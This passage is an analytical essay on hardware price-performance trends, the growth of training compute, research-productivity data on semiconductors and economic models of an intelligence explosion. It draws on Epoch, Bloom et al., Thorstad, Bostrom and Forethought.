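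Cotra's hardware assumption did better. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* studied graphics processors (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021 and found that the number of operations per second a dollar bought had doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for GPUs common in machine learning. Cotra had assumed 2.5 years, almost exactly the overall figure.

Grace assumed in 2015 that prices fell tenfold every four years, but in Epoch's data a tenfold fall takes 8.2 years. On the four-year assumption, Grace calculated that hardware for a detailed brain simulation would fall to $100 an hour between 2027 and 2055, depending on the level of detail. At the slower rate, the range becomes 2039 to 2097.

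A newer series, Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, is based on actual purchases. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch took the combined peak performance of all the AI chips sold and divided it by the money spent on them, in constant dollars. The calculation covers 24 kinds of chip. Performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of charts updated in November 2026, still gives the same rate.

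Three years is a short record, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40 percent a year. Nvidia's prices also include a large profit. Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch priced the TPU at what Google pays to have it made, not what a customer would pay. If competition reduced Nvidia's margin, performance per dollar would see a one-time improvement without any better technology.

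Comparing individual chips covers Cotra's period better. In Epoch's data, the GB300, which entered the series in 2025, has 3.7 times the performance per dollar of the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Performance per dollar therefore doubled every 2.6 years, or slightly faster after fully adjusting for inflation since 2020. Cotra's estimate of 2.5 years has been good so far.

All these rates depend on what counts as an operation. Scientific calculations typically use numbers stored in 32 or 64 binary digits, or bits, but neural networks work well despite rounding errors, so chip makers have added circuits for 16-bit, 8-bit and now 4-bit numbers. Operations on shorter numbers are less precise, but they need smaller circuits and less memory traffic, so a chip can often do twice as many when the numbers are half as long.

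Epoch's newer series corrects for this by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. The P100 of 2016 and the GB300 show how much the choice of measure matters. According to Epoch, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 in constant dollars and scores roughly 200 times as high. The other rows use Nvidia's specifications for the two chips.

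| What is counted | Gain per dollar, 2016 to 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in each chip's shortest number format for neural networks (16-bit, then 4-bit) | about 150 times | 1.25 years |
| Operations × bits (Epoch's measure) | 37 times | 1.7 years |
| 16-bit operations on both chips | about 24 times | 2.0 years |
| Ordinary 32-bit operations on both chips | about 1.6 times | about 14 years |

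The full 150-fold gain is the 24-fold gain at 16 bits multiplied by about 6. Going from 16 bits to 4 contributes a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from extra 4-bit circuits, which let the GB300 do three times as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones instead of twice as many. Epoch's correction removes the factor of 4 but not the 1.5. Developers have so far used 4-bit numbers mainly to run finished models, so the 16-bit row is a better guide to the cost of training.

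Even the factor of 24 came only partly from smaller transistors. Like other AI chips since 2017, the GB300 has circuits, absent from the P100, designed to multiply the grids of numbers that neural networks consist of. Performance per dollar has barely improved for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which benefits from neither these circuits nor shorter numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts Epoch's data for standard 32-bit performance, so it leaves out much of what buyers of AI chips now pay for. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports that 16-bit performance per chip, regardless of price, grows by 36 percent a year.

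The gains from using shorter numbers have to end, like the gains from shorter clock cycles in the 1990s. Halving the length of a 4-bit number twice leaves a single bit. A forecaster who extends the 1.25-year doubling time repeats the mistake of those who extended the clock-speed trend.

Energy efficiency has improved at nearly the same rate as 16-bit price-performance. In 2024 Epoch found that the leading AI chips performed about 40 percent more operations per watt each year, a doubling every two years. Nvidia's ratings are consistent with Epoch's estimate. The P100 draws up to 250 watts. The GB300 draws about 1,400, or 5.6 times as much, and performs 134 times as many 16-bit operations per second, so operations per watt rose 24-fold in nine years.

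### How much of the growth comes from better chips

According to *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, for a total of roughly 10,000-fold. If operations per dollar grow by a factor of 1.4 a year, a common round figure, then the rest must come from elsewhere:

5 / 1.4 = 3.6

With Epoch's newer figure for price-performance, it is:

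5 / 1.49 = 3.4

Epoch separately estimates that the cost of a training run has grown 3.5-fold a year. Since 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2, higher spending and better price-performance together account for all of the growth in training compute. The match is closer than should be expected from series that cover different periods, since the price-performance series begins in 2023 and the training series in 2020. Measured in doublings, better price-performance accounts for about a quarter of the growth and higher spending for the rest.

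The factor of 3.5 already includes longer training runs, because a developer that keeps its chips busy for six months instead of three uses up twice as much of their working life or pays twice the rent. Lower-precision number formats contribute separately, because the compute total counts operations while Epoch's price series counts operations multiplied by bits. If developers moved from 16-bit to 8-bit training once in six years, the change would account for about 12 percent growth a year and reduce the factor left for spending to 3.0.

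Epoch's quarterly table allows the same calculation for all the AI chips it covers, whatever their buyers used them for:

| Change over one year | Spending | Performance per dollar | Total performance sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to late 2024 | 2.5 times | 1.4 times | 3.6 times |
| Late 2024 to late 2025 | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |

In the second year, better chips contributed slightly more than extra spending. Buyers switched to Blackwell that year, so this may not happen again soon. They spent $60 billion on these chips in the last quarter of 2025, up from less than $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023.

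For most of the period, Moore's Law and related trends were a poor guide to the size of training runs. Growth of 49 percent a year multiplies compute by 11 in six years. A forecaster in 2020 who predicted chip prices perfectly but assumed constant budgets would have been wrong about training compute by a factor of roughly 900.

### What could slow the growth

Spending on AI training can grow faster than the technology improves for only a limited time. If the cost of the largest training run starts at $1 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, it reaches $300 billion in four and a half years. That is about 1 percent of US GDP, the ceiling Cotra assumed. Physical supply may limit growth sooner. *Trends in AI* reports that the total performance of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the compute used in the largest training run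 keeps growing fivefold a year, its share of all new chips doubles every year. At that rate, a run's share would rise from 5 percent to more than 100 percent within five years.

Electricity is the most clearly measured limit. If training compute grows fivefold a year while chips become 1.4 times as efficient, runs of the same length need about 3.6 times as much power each year. According to Epoch's 2026 data, the largest AI data centres are close to a gigawatt, enough power for roughly a million US homes, and one of that size takes about two years to build. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If nobody builds a larger one first, the computing capacity of the largest site will grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year. To keep increasing training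 compute fivefold a year, developers would have to train for longer or spread a run over several sites.

Memory speed has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. An AI chip fetches the network's numbers from stacks of memory beside the processor. The GB300 can move about 11 times as much data per second as the P100 but can perform 134 times as many 16-bit operations, so it can fetch less than a tenth as much data per operation. A chip runs below its peak speed when it has to wait for data. Epoch warns that, for this and other reasons, real performance per dollar can differ substantially from the specifications. The memory shortage that began in late 2025 adds to the cost.

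Packaging joins the processor to its memory through thousands of very fine connections, usually across a thin layer of silicon. These connections are too numerous and too fine to make by soldering the parts to a circuit board, and few factories can make them at scale. In a 2024 study of whether training could keep growing until 2030, Epoch expected packaging and high-speed memory to limit the supply of AI chips more than processor production would. It found electricity to be a slightly tighter constraint than chip supply. Epoch still thought a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030, and in 2026 it wrote that the main trends "appear set to continue through 2030".

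New transistor generations will give less help than they used to. According to Tom's Hardware, manufacturers now introduce one about every three years, with smaller improvements in between. If price-performance nevertheless keeps growing by 49 percent a year, the growth of training compute depends on spending as follows:

| Yearly growth in spending on the largest run | Yearly growth in training compute | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
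|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 5.2 times | 4.2 years |
| 2 times | 3.0 times | 6.3 years |
| 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 8.6 years |
| No growth | 1.5 times | 17 years |

With Cotra's hardware assumption of a doubling every 2.5 years, the last row would be 25 years.

This changes how a forecast spreads probability across years, as well as its date. Suppose that transformative AI requires some unknown amount of training compute, which is equally likely to fall in any of the next several orders of magnitude. Compute growing fivefold a year would cover 3.5 orders of magnitude in five years, but with constant spending it would cover less than one. A forecaster who expects spending to level off around 2030 should therefore put about four times as much probability on the five years before that as on the five years after, unless better algorithms make up the difference.

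## The growing research effort behind each doubling

Kurzweil's reply to Yudkowsky depended on chips becoming harder to improve. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many human researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Critics of the idea of an intelligence explosion cite this as evidence against it, but transistor counts grew so much more than research effort did that the same figures also support it.

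### How the economists counted researchers

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending rather than headcount. They added up the yearly research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, then divided it by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives the number of graduates the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers. Some of these companies also did research unrelated to processors, so in the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) used patents to estimate the relevant share. Three quarters of Intel's patents were for semiconductors in 1970, but only 8 percent were by 2010.

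They then applied a simple identity:

growth rate of transistor count = research productivity × effective researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that transistor counts doubled every two years throughout the period, rather than measuring the growth rate year by year. It expresses this growth as 35 percent a year, a continuously compounded rate equal to 41 percent over a full year. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so if the growth rate was constant, research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its starting value. It fell by about 6.8 percent a year, or by about half every ten years.

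"Research productivity fell" therefore means that each researcher contributed a smaller percentage improvement, not that researchers got worse at their jobs or that each added fewer transistors. Research effort grew 18-fold over the 43 years, which contain 21.5 doublings, so each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before (the 21.5th root of 18 is 1.14).

### Criticisms of the measurement

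A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. The latest doubling adds tens of millions of times as many transistors as a doubling in the early 1970s did, so it is unsurprising that it takes more people.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the measured change in research productivity depends on how an "idea" is defined. Growth, counted in transistors added per year, was more than a million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971. Researchers became about 64,000 times more productive over that period if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but 18 times less productive if it adds a fixed percentage. Bloom and colleagues, who use the percentage definition, concede that they chose it for convenience and that their title might more accurately have asked whether exponential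 growth is getting harder to achieve.

For forecasting chips, the definition hardly matters. An 18-fold increase in research accompanied the same increase in transistors whatever one calls an idea.

Guzey and colleagues also question the 18-fold figure itself. They show that four adjustments would more than eliminate it:

- Leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors reduces the rise from 18-fold to 8-fold, as Bloom and colleagues' own narrowest estimate does.
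- If half of the remaining research went into other semiconductor products, such as solar cells and sensors, the rise is 4-fold.
- If the most talented people moved into software, leaving researchers who each had a quarter as many ideas, there was no rise at all.
- If ageing companies also became half as good at using ideas, doubling transistor counts got easier.

The first adjustment is supported by data, but the others are suppositions. The third also overlaps with a correction in the original method, since less talented researchers should earn less and so count for less. Guzey and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that the research needed for each doubling stayed constant, but they argue that nobody should rely on the exact figure.

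The blog Nintil also tested whether Intel had become inefficient and was distorting the total. Intel spent far more on research than any other company in the data, and its spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while its rival AMD's rose only 2.4-fold. But AMD had stopped making its own chips, so Nintil repeated the calculation without Intel and all other chip designers. It used only TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for AMD and others, and suppliers of manufacturing equipment. Their research effort, adjusted for wages, still rose about 8-fold between 1995 and 2015, so Intel alone did not account for the increase.

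### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) uses the chip data to argue that self-improving machines are unlikely to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people in a short time. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish near the surface are caught first and those that remain are deeper and warier. Drug research shows the same pattern. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

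Machines might be better researchers than people. Thorstad grants, for example, that they could learn the growing body of earlier discoveries much faster. But he describes the shortage of easy discoveries as a feature "of problems, not agents", so a better researcher faces it too. Even a slow decline in research productivity would add up to a large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

Thorstad also argues that a single slow component can hold back the whole process. By Amdahl's law, if machines cannot speed up a tenth of the work, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires people or machines to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of this could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a good argument against infinite growth but a weaker one against a large acceleration,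 since a tenfold speed-up would reduce a two-year doubling time to about ten weeks.

An explosion in chip performance would not necessarily be an explosion in intelligence, either. Thorstad notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. He doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent, and asks anyone who believes they did to explain what "intelligent" means.

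Thorstad is right that changing who does the research does not make the problem easier. However, declining research productivity means that a *fixed* amount of research achieves less over time, as he points out in a footnote, and in an intelligence explosion the amount of research grows. If each doubling takes 14 percent more research than the last, after ten more doublings the next one will take about four times as much research as a doubling takes now. If the researchers are programs, the same ten doublings might let a company run a thousand times as many of them.

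### The same data as evidence for an explosion

Economists compare these two rates of growth with a number called the returns to research, or *r*. It is the number of times a technology's performance doubles for each doubling of research input. An 18-fold rise in research is 4.17 doublings, and transistor counts doubled 21.5 times:

r = 21.5 / 4.17 = 5.2

Reading the 35 percent as growth over a full year gives 18.6 doublings and an *r* of 4.5. Either way, *r* is far above 1.

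To see why 1 is the important value, consider the equation that Bloom and colleagues propose to explain their results, written here in a slightly more general form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × S^λ

Here *A* is the level of the technology and *S* is research input. The exponent β describes how quickly progress gets harder as the technology improves. The exponent λ describes how much more progress a larger research effort makes at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if they duplicate some of each other's work, λ is less than 1. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

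growth rate = S^λ / A^β

For the growth rate to stay constant, S^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Each doubling of research then supports *r* = λ/β doublings of the technology. Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1 and find that β is about 0.2 for chips, so *r* is about 5.

Now suppose that machines do the research and that their number rises in proportion to *A*. This could happen if a fixed budget bought twice as much computing after each doubling. In suitable units, *S* equals *A*, and:

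growth rate = A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so *r* is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate, and *A* becomes infinite in a finite time. Moravec studied this equation, with 1 + λ − β as his exponent *p*. If *r* is below 1, the technology keeps improving but at a falling percentage rate.

Yudkowsky illustrated a similar threshold with the first nuclear reactor, though he cautioned that he was not arguing by analogy. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium in short steps. After each of the early steps, the reaction rose and then levelled off. Once each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, the reaction doubled every two minutes until the team stopped it.

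With the chip figures, each doubling of *A* makes the next one about 15 percent harder but supplies twice as many researchers, so the next doubling takes 57 percent as long. If the machines' research effort starts equal to the human effort, and transistor counts are doubling every two years at that point, *A* becomes infinite after 3.6 years. Without the increase in difficulty, as in the continuous speed explosion, it would take 2.9 years. The increase that Bloom and colleagues measured therefore adds less than nine months.

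The date is much less certain than *r*. When research and technology both grow steadily, the data reveal only the ratio of λ to β, and many pairs of values have the same ratio:

| λ | β | r | Time until *A* becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 3.6 years |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 5 | 4.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 7.2 years |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 5 | 14.4 years |

Only enormous errors in counting researchers could bring *r* below 1. The next table uses four of the working paper's methods of counting researchers.

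| Research counted | Rise, 1971 to 2014 | r |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's semiconductor share only | 8-fold | 7.2 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 5.2 |
| Broad, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 4.6 |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 2.5 |

For *r* to equal 1, research would have had to rise as much as transistor counts did, about three million-fold. Guzey and colleagues' corrections raise *r*, because if research rose less than Bloom and colleagues thought, each doubling of it achieved more. If the 18-fold figure is too high, there is less evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, but more evidence for an explosion.

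### Whether machine researchers would get the same returns

The derivation uses *A* for both the technology and the number of machine researchers. Bloom and colleagues measured transistors per chip, but the number of machine researchers a budget can run depends on price-performance, and how fast each one works depends partly on serial speed. Research effort doubled about every 10.3 years on average from 1971 to 2014. Dividing 10.3 years by the doubling time of another quantity gives a rough *r* for that quantity, if research effort grew at the same rate over the years that doubling time covers.

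| Quantity | Doubling time | Rough r |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per processor, 1971–2014 | 2 years | 5.2 |
| Transistors per mm² on Intel's processors, 1971–2014 | 2.8 years | 3.7 |
| Operations per second per dollar, graphics processors, 2006–2021 | 2.5 years | 4.2 |
| Clock frequency of Intel's fastest desktop processor, 2004–2014 | 47 years | 0.2 |

The second row is lower than the first because chips also became larger. Intel's first microprocessor covered about 12 square millimetres, and its largest Xeon E5 of 2014 covered 662.

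For clock frequency, *r* is far below 1. Serial speed rose faster than clock frequency, but these data still give little support to an explosion that depends on each machine thinking faster. They give much more support to one in which a budget buys more and more machine researchers, as Solomonoff imagined. However, many researchers working in parallel are more likely to duplicate each other's work than a few fast ones, which would lower λ.

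#### Equipment counted as researchers

The number of effective researchers in these figures partly reflects spending on machines and materials. According to Nintil, much of the industry's research spending plausibly goes on equipment. If computing became cheaper, the same budget would buy more AI labour, but the prices of clean rooms and lithography machines would not fall as much.

Suppose that research input combines the two as follows, where *a* is the importance of labour, between 0 and 1:

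S = labour^a × equipment^(1−a)

If AI labour rises in proportion to *A* while equipment stays fixed, *S* rises only as A^a. Growth then accelerates only if *a* × *r* is above 1. This condition is not very demanding, since *a* has to be more than 0.2 with an *r* of 5, and more than 0.4 with Intel's *r* of 2.5.

But this formula assumes that more labour can always make up for scarce equipment, though less and less effectively. If every experiment needs a certain number of hours on a lithography machine, and analysis cannot replace those hours, research stops growing once the machines are fully booked. Each doubling would then take about 14 percent longer than the last, however many AI researchers were available. The truth is probably between these cases, since better analysis can replace some experiments but not all. The spending totals cannot be used to work out where, because they do not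 separate people from equipment, and this is the most serious gap in the argument from *r* to an explosion.

#### Knowledge from outside the industry

Chip makers also benefited from research they did not pay for, such as discoveries in materials science. Bloom and colleagues point out that outside research makes an industry's own research look more productive, so it cannot explain the decline in productivity they found. But it does inflate *r*. If half of the doublings depended on outside research that machines did not also expand, *r* would be about 2.6. Such research would have to account for more than four fifths of the doublings to bring *r* below 1.

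Results for other technologies give less support to the prospect of an explosion. The working paper estimates a β of 3.4 for the productivity of the US economy as a whole (an *r* of about 0.3) and of 4.5 to 7.2 for corn yields (an *r* of 0.1 to 0.2). The economists found less resistance to progress in chips than in almost anything else they studied. If machine researchers had to improve the mines, power plants and factories that chip makers rely on, they would probably do so more slowly than the rate of Moore's Law.

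#### A sudden increase in research

Companies took 43 years to increase their research effort 18-fold, while machines do it in a little over three years in the fastest version of the model. Bloom and colleagues expect more duplication when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually, so a λ inferred from decades of slow growth may be too high for an explosion. With β at 0.2, λ would have to fall below 0.2 to prevent acceleration. At that level, doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by less than 15 percent. That seems very low, though nobody has seen an industry's research effort grow this quickly.

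#### Whether past returns persist

Thorstad criticizes Chalmers for basing a claim about many future rounds of improvement on one example, the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. The chip record is much better evidence, since it covers more than 21 doublings. But an intelligence explosion would consist entirely of further doublings, and the equation assumes that β stays the same throughout.

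Returns appear to have fallen already. Nintil calculates that research by TSMC and the equipment makers rose 8.1-fold between 1995 and 2015, or by three doublings. If transistor counts doubled ten times in those 20 years, *r* was about 3.3. Some of the fall from 5.2 may come from the choice of companies, because TSMC began the period well behind Intel and had to spend more as it caught up.

A rough estimate of *r* for the following decade is lower still. Between 2014 and 2024, yearly research spending rose about 3.6-fold at TSMC and about fourfold at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. After allowing for wage growth of around 40 percent, research effort doubled about one and a half times. The comparison of Nvidia's chips showed that transistor density on a single piece of silicon was doubling roughly every three years, which is a little over three doublings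 in the decade. *r* was therefore between 2 and 2.5, compared with 3.7 for density over the longer period. Two companies are a small sample, but if the decline is real, the difficulty of improving chips is growing faster than an equation with a constant β predicts. Physical limits would eventually reduce *r* to zero.

An *r* of 2.5 would still permit a large acceleration before then. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a draft reply to recent philosophical critics, distinguishes weak and strong versions of the hypothesis that progress will become very rapid once AI contributes to AI research, and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one. Thorstad's argument is also compatible with a weaker version, since he accepts that declining research productivity may not greatly hinder modest advances beyond present knowledge.

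Suppose chip density starts by doubling every three years, *r* is 2.5, λ is 1 and research input rises in proportion to density. The next ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take about seven years instead of thirty. If AI labour could not replace equipment at all, and the amount of equipment stayed fixed, the same ten doublings would take more than a century.

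## Chip progress as one feedback loop among several

A thousandfold improvement in chips in seven years would be very fast by historical standards, but many people who expect an intelligence explosion have something faster in mind. From about 2010 they relied less and less on new chips. In 2012 Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon defended the possibility of an explosion without assuming that Moore's Law would continue, that progress in hardware determines progress in software, or that a faster computer necessarily thinks faster. Clock speeds had been nearly flat for eight years, so relying on a forecast of serial speed would have weakened their argument.

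### Why Yudkowsky expected software to matter more

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky treated self-improvement as a choice between investments. If an AI can reinvest its gains, it should prefer whatever grows fastest per unit of time. An investment that returns 100-fold in a year sounds better than one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour, but the second compounds to:

1.001^8,760 = about 6,300-fold in a year

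New generations of chips take years, but an AI might rewrite parts of its own code in hours, and it could buy time on existing computers almost as quickly. Yudkowsky expected improvements from changing the code to reach a limit eventually, but thought an AI would have a strong incentive to improve itself as far as it could that way before waiting for a chip factory.

He also expected better algorithms to matter more than speed, remarking that the dominant species on Earth is not the one with the fastest neurons. He attributed most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to better neural algorithms rather than to the fourfold difference in brain size. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if better algorithms had only let our ancestors do the same thinking with fewer neurons, their brains should have shrunk. Their brains grew instead, which suggests that better algorithms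 made additional neurons more valuable.

An improved algorithm also helps an AI more when the AI runs on more hardware. Similarly, an innovation that costs $1 million and improves everything a company does by 1 percent is a terrible purchase for a $10 million company but an excellent one for a $1 billion company. Yudkowsky called it "entirely pointless" to predict AI by graphing Moore's Law, because there is no fixed threshold for the graph to cross when the amount of hardware that human-level AI needs keeps changing as algorithms improve.

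Later data support him on new chips but not on hardware in general. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organization Forethought, reports that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model of a given ability about threefold a year. Combining this with Epoch's figures for spending and price-performance gives the growth in "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms:

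3.5 (spending) × 1.49 (price-performance) × 3 (algorithms) = about 16-fold a year

Measured in doublings, price-performance accounts for about a seventh of this growth, algorithms for two fifths, and spending for the rest. New chips have contributed least, as Yudkowsky expected. He also wrote that hardware usually contributes less to AI than software does, but for recent language models the two hardware terms, price-performance and spending, together account for 60 percent of the growth.

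### What happens if the software comes late

Critics of the hardware-based forecasts by Moravec and others often argued that the software would take much longer. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, asked what would follow if the critics were right. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg's summary of their talk, concludes that an early transition would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one.

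If hardware limits AI progress, the first human-level system appears when the largest affordable computer becomes just powerful enough to run it. Copies are expensive and few at first, and their number grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper. If software is the limit, hardware keeps getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing idea. When they find it, they can run many copies at once, or fewer at higher speed if the work can be divided among processors.

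Suppose a human-level system would need a $1 billion computer today, and price-performance doubles every two years. If the software were ready now, $1 billion would buy enough hardware for one system. The same money would buy enough for 32 systems if the software arrived in 10 years, about 1,000 if it arrived in 20, and about 33,000 if it arrived in 30.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses the term for hardware that is ready to run powerful AI as soon as the software exists. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) calls the same situation a "computing overhang" and argues that it follows if Moore's Law continues. This makes slow progress in software much less reassuring. But the size of the jump when the software arrives depends on how fast hardware improves. If the doubling time were three years rather than two, a 20-year delay in software would give about 100 systems instead of 1,000.

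The argument also assumes that nobody finds a good use for the cheap hardware in the meantime. But AI developers have spent more on each generation of models, so little suitable hardware would be idle if the discovery came late. Their training runs create a different overhang, because the chips used to train a model can then run many copies of it. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, averages 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP per second if it lasts 100 days. If a human-level system needed 10^15 FLOP per second, as in Cotra's estimate for the brain, the same chips could run about 58,000 copies on the day training finished.

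### Bostrom's model of 2014

Bostrom gave hardware a smaller place in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* than in his forecasts of the 1990s. He asked how quickly a machine would go from human-level to far superhuman intelligence, and modelled its progress as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort people and machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists hardware among the things that might have low recalcitrance. A project could expand by orders of magnitude just by buying more computers. In the longer run it would benefit from Moore's Law, and chip makers might expand production if demand from AI raised prices.

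In Bostrom's main example, people apply a constant effort *c*, and the system's intelligence *I* doubles every 18 months, which he considered roughly the historical rate for hardware and software combined. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/*I*:

dI/dt = c / (1/I) = c × I

Once the system works on itself, its own effort, which Bostrom sets equal to *I*, is added to the people's:

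dI/dt = (c + I) × I

Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which the system contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone else does. In his model, its intelligence doubles in the next 7.5 months and becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover. Computing power also becomes infinite in a finite time in Moravec's 1999 equations.

The assumption of constant effort is unrealistic, since the chip industry's research effort rose 18-fold while transistor counts kept doubling. But if improvements get harder at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured for chips, and human effort stays constant after the crossover, the infinity still arrives after about 23 months instead of 18.

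It is harder to say when the crossover would happen. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates this with the example of Google's search engine, which Google's own staff use. If they spend 0.5 percent of their working time searching, a 10 percent faster search engine saves them 0.05 percent of their working time. A project has to supply most of its own inputs before this feedback becomes strong.

The guide calls Bostrom's case for a fast transition weak. Before a system reached human level, its developers would probably have used up the easy gains from buying hardware or letting it read the internet. More effort also does not always have a visible effect. Public spending on renewable energy research rose steeply around 1980, but several measures of progress in the technology stayed on nearly the same trend. Bostrom also gives no scale for measuring a doubling of *I*.

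### Software, chip technology and chip production

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, also at Forethought, divided the feedback into three loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). AI systems could improve the software used to build the next AI systems, improve chip technology, or increase the number of chips that factories produce. The cycle times and limits in the table are rough estimates for current technology.

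| Loop | What AI labour improves | Time for one cycle | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data, ways of using finished models | Weeks to months | Unknown, perhaps 1,000-fold or more |
| Chip technology | Chip designs, materials, manufacturing processes | Two to three years for a design, longer for a new process | About 200-fold in energy efficiency for conventional circuits |
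| Chip production | Factories, manufacturing equipment, power plants | Two to four years | Limited by energy, materials and space |

The 1,000-fold figure for software comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse. They expect the largest training runs to grow about 10,000-fold before power and other constraints stop further growth, and they assume that algorithms will keep improving in the same ratio to compute as before. The figure is therefore an extrapolation, not a limit derived from the theory of learning.

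Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that an explosion could start with software alone, with software and chip technology, or with all three loops. If software stalled, the other two loops could still produce an explosion, though it would begin more gradually. They estimate that effective compute could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine such loops. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop's strength. If a 1 percent improvement in algorithms eventually leads to a further 0.6 percent improvement, the loop has a strength of 0.6, and by itself the loop's effects die away. In the version with economic feedback, better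 AI also brings in money for more chips and data. Suitably defined, the strengths of these channels add up, so strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 would total 1.1. With a total above 1, AI progress would accelerate even without any growth in outside inputs. The process would still take time, because the money must first be turned into working chips.

### AI in chip design and the time it takes to make chips

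AI systems already do some of the work in the chip technology loop. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a learning system, later named AlphaChip, could arrange the large components of a chip in under six hours. Google has used AlphaChip for several generations of its AI chips, the TPUs, and says that in the blocks AlphaChip laid out for the 2024 version, the wires were 6.2 percent shorter than in human experts' layouts.

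Kahng, the former chair of the roadmap's design group, and his colleagues tested the published method in 2023 and found that older techniques generally did better. Google replied that they had skipped a step it considered essential, training the system on earlier chips first. Either way, a 6 percent reduction in wire length in some blocks is small compared with the 40 percent annual improvement in AI chips' efficiency.

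Nvidia has reported larger savings in labour. Whenever it moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw a library of small standard circuits, which used to take about ten people most of a year. In 2022 its chief scientist, Bill Dally, said a program running on a couple of GPUs could produce 92 percent of the library in a few days. In 2023 Nvidia announced software that uses GPUs to calculate the patterns on lithography masks about 40 times as fast as before. This is the kind of feedback Jed Harris described in his reply to Yudkowsky.

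AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improved both software and chip design. It sped up a calculation used to train Google's Gemini models, which shortened their training by 1 percent. It also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. Google could use the software improvement immediately, but could use the revised circuit only in a future chip.

That wait would remain even if AI did all the design work. On the most advanced processes, a wafer spends three months or longer in the factory and goes through more than a thousand steps, mostly in sequence. Packaging and testing add more time, and if the first chips have a fault, the designers have to correct it and wait again. If a new processor takes 24 months to design and 6 to manufacture and test, eliminating the design time would make each cycle five times as fast. Further progress in AI design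 would not shorten the remaining 6 months, which act like the fixed delay that removed the infinity from Yudkowsky's series.

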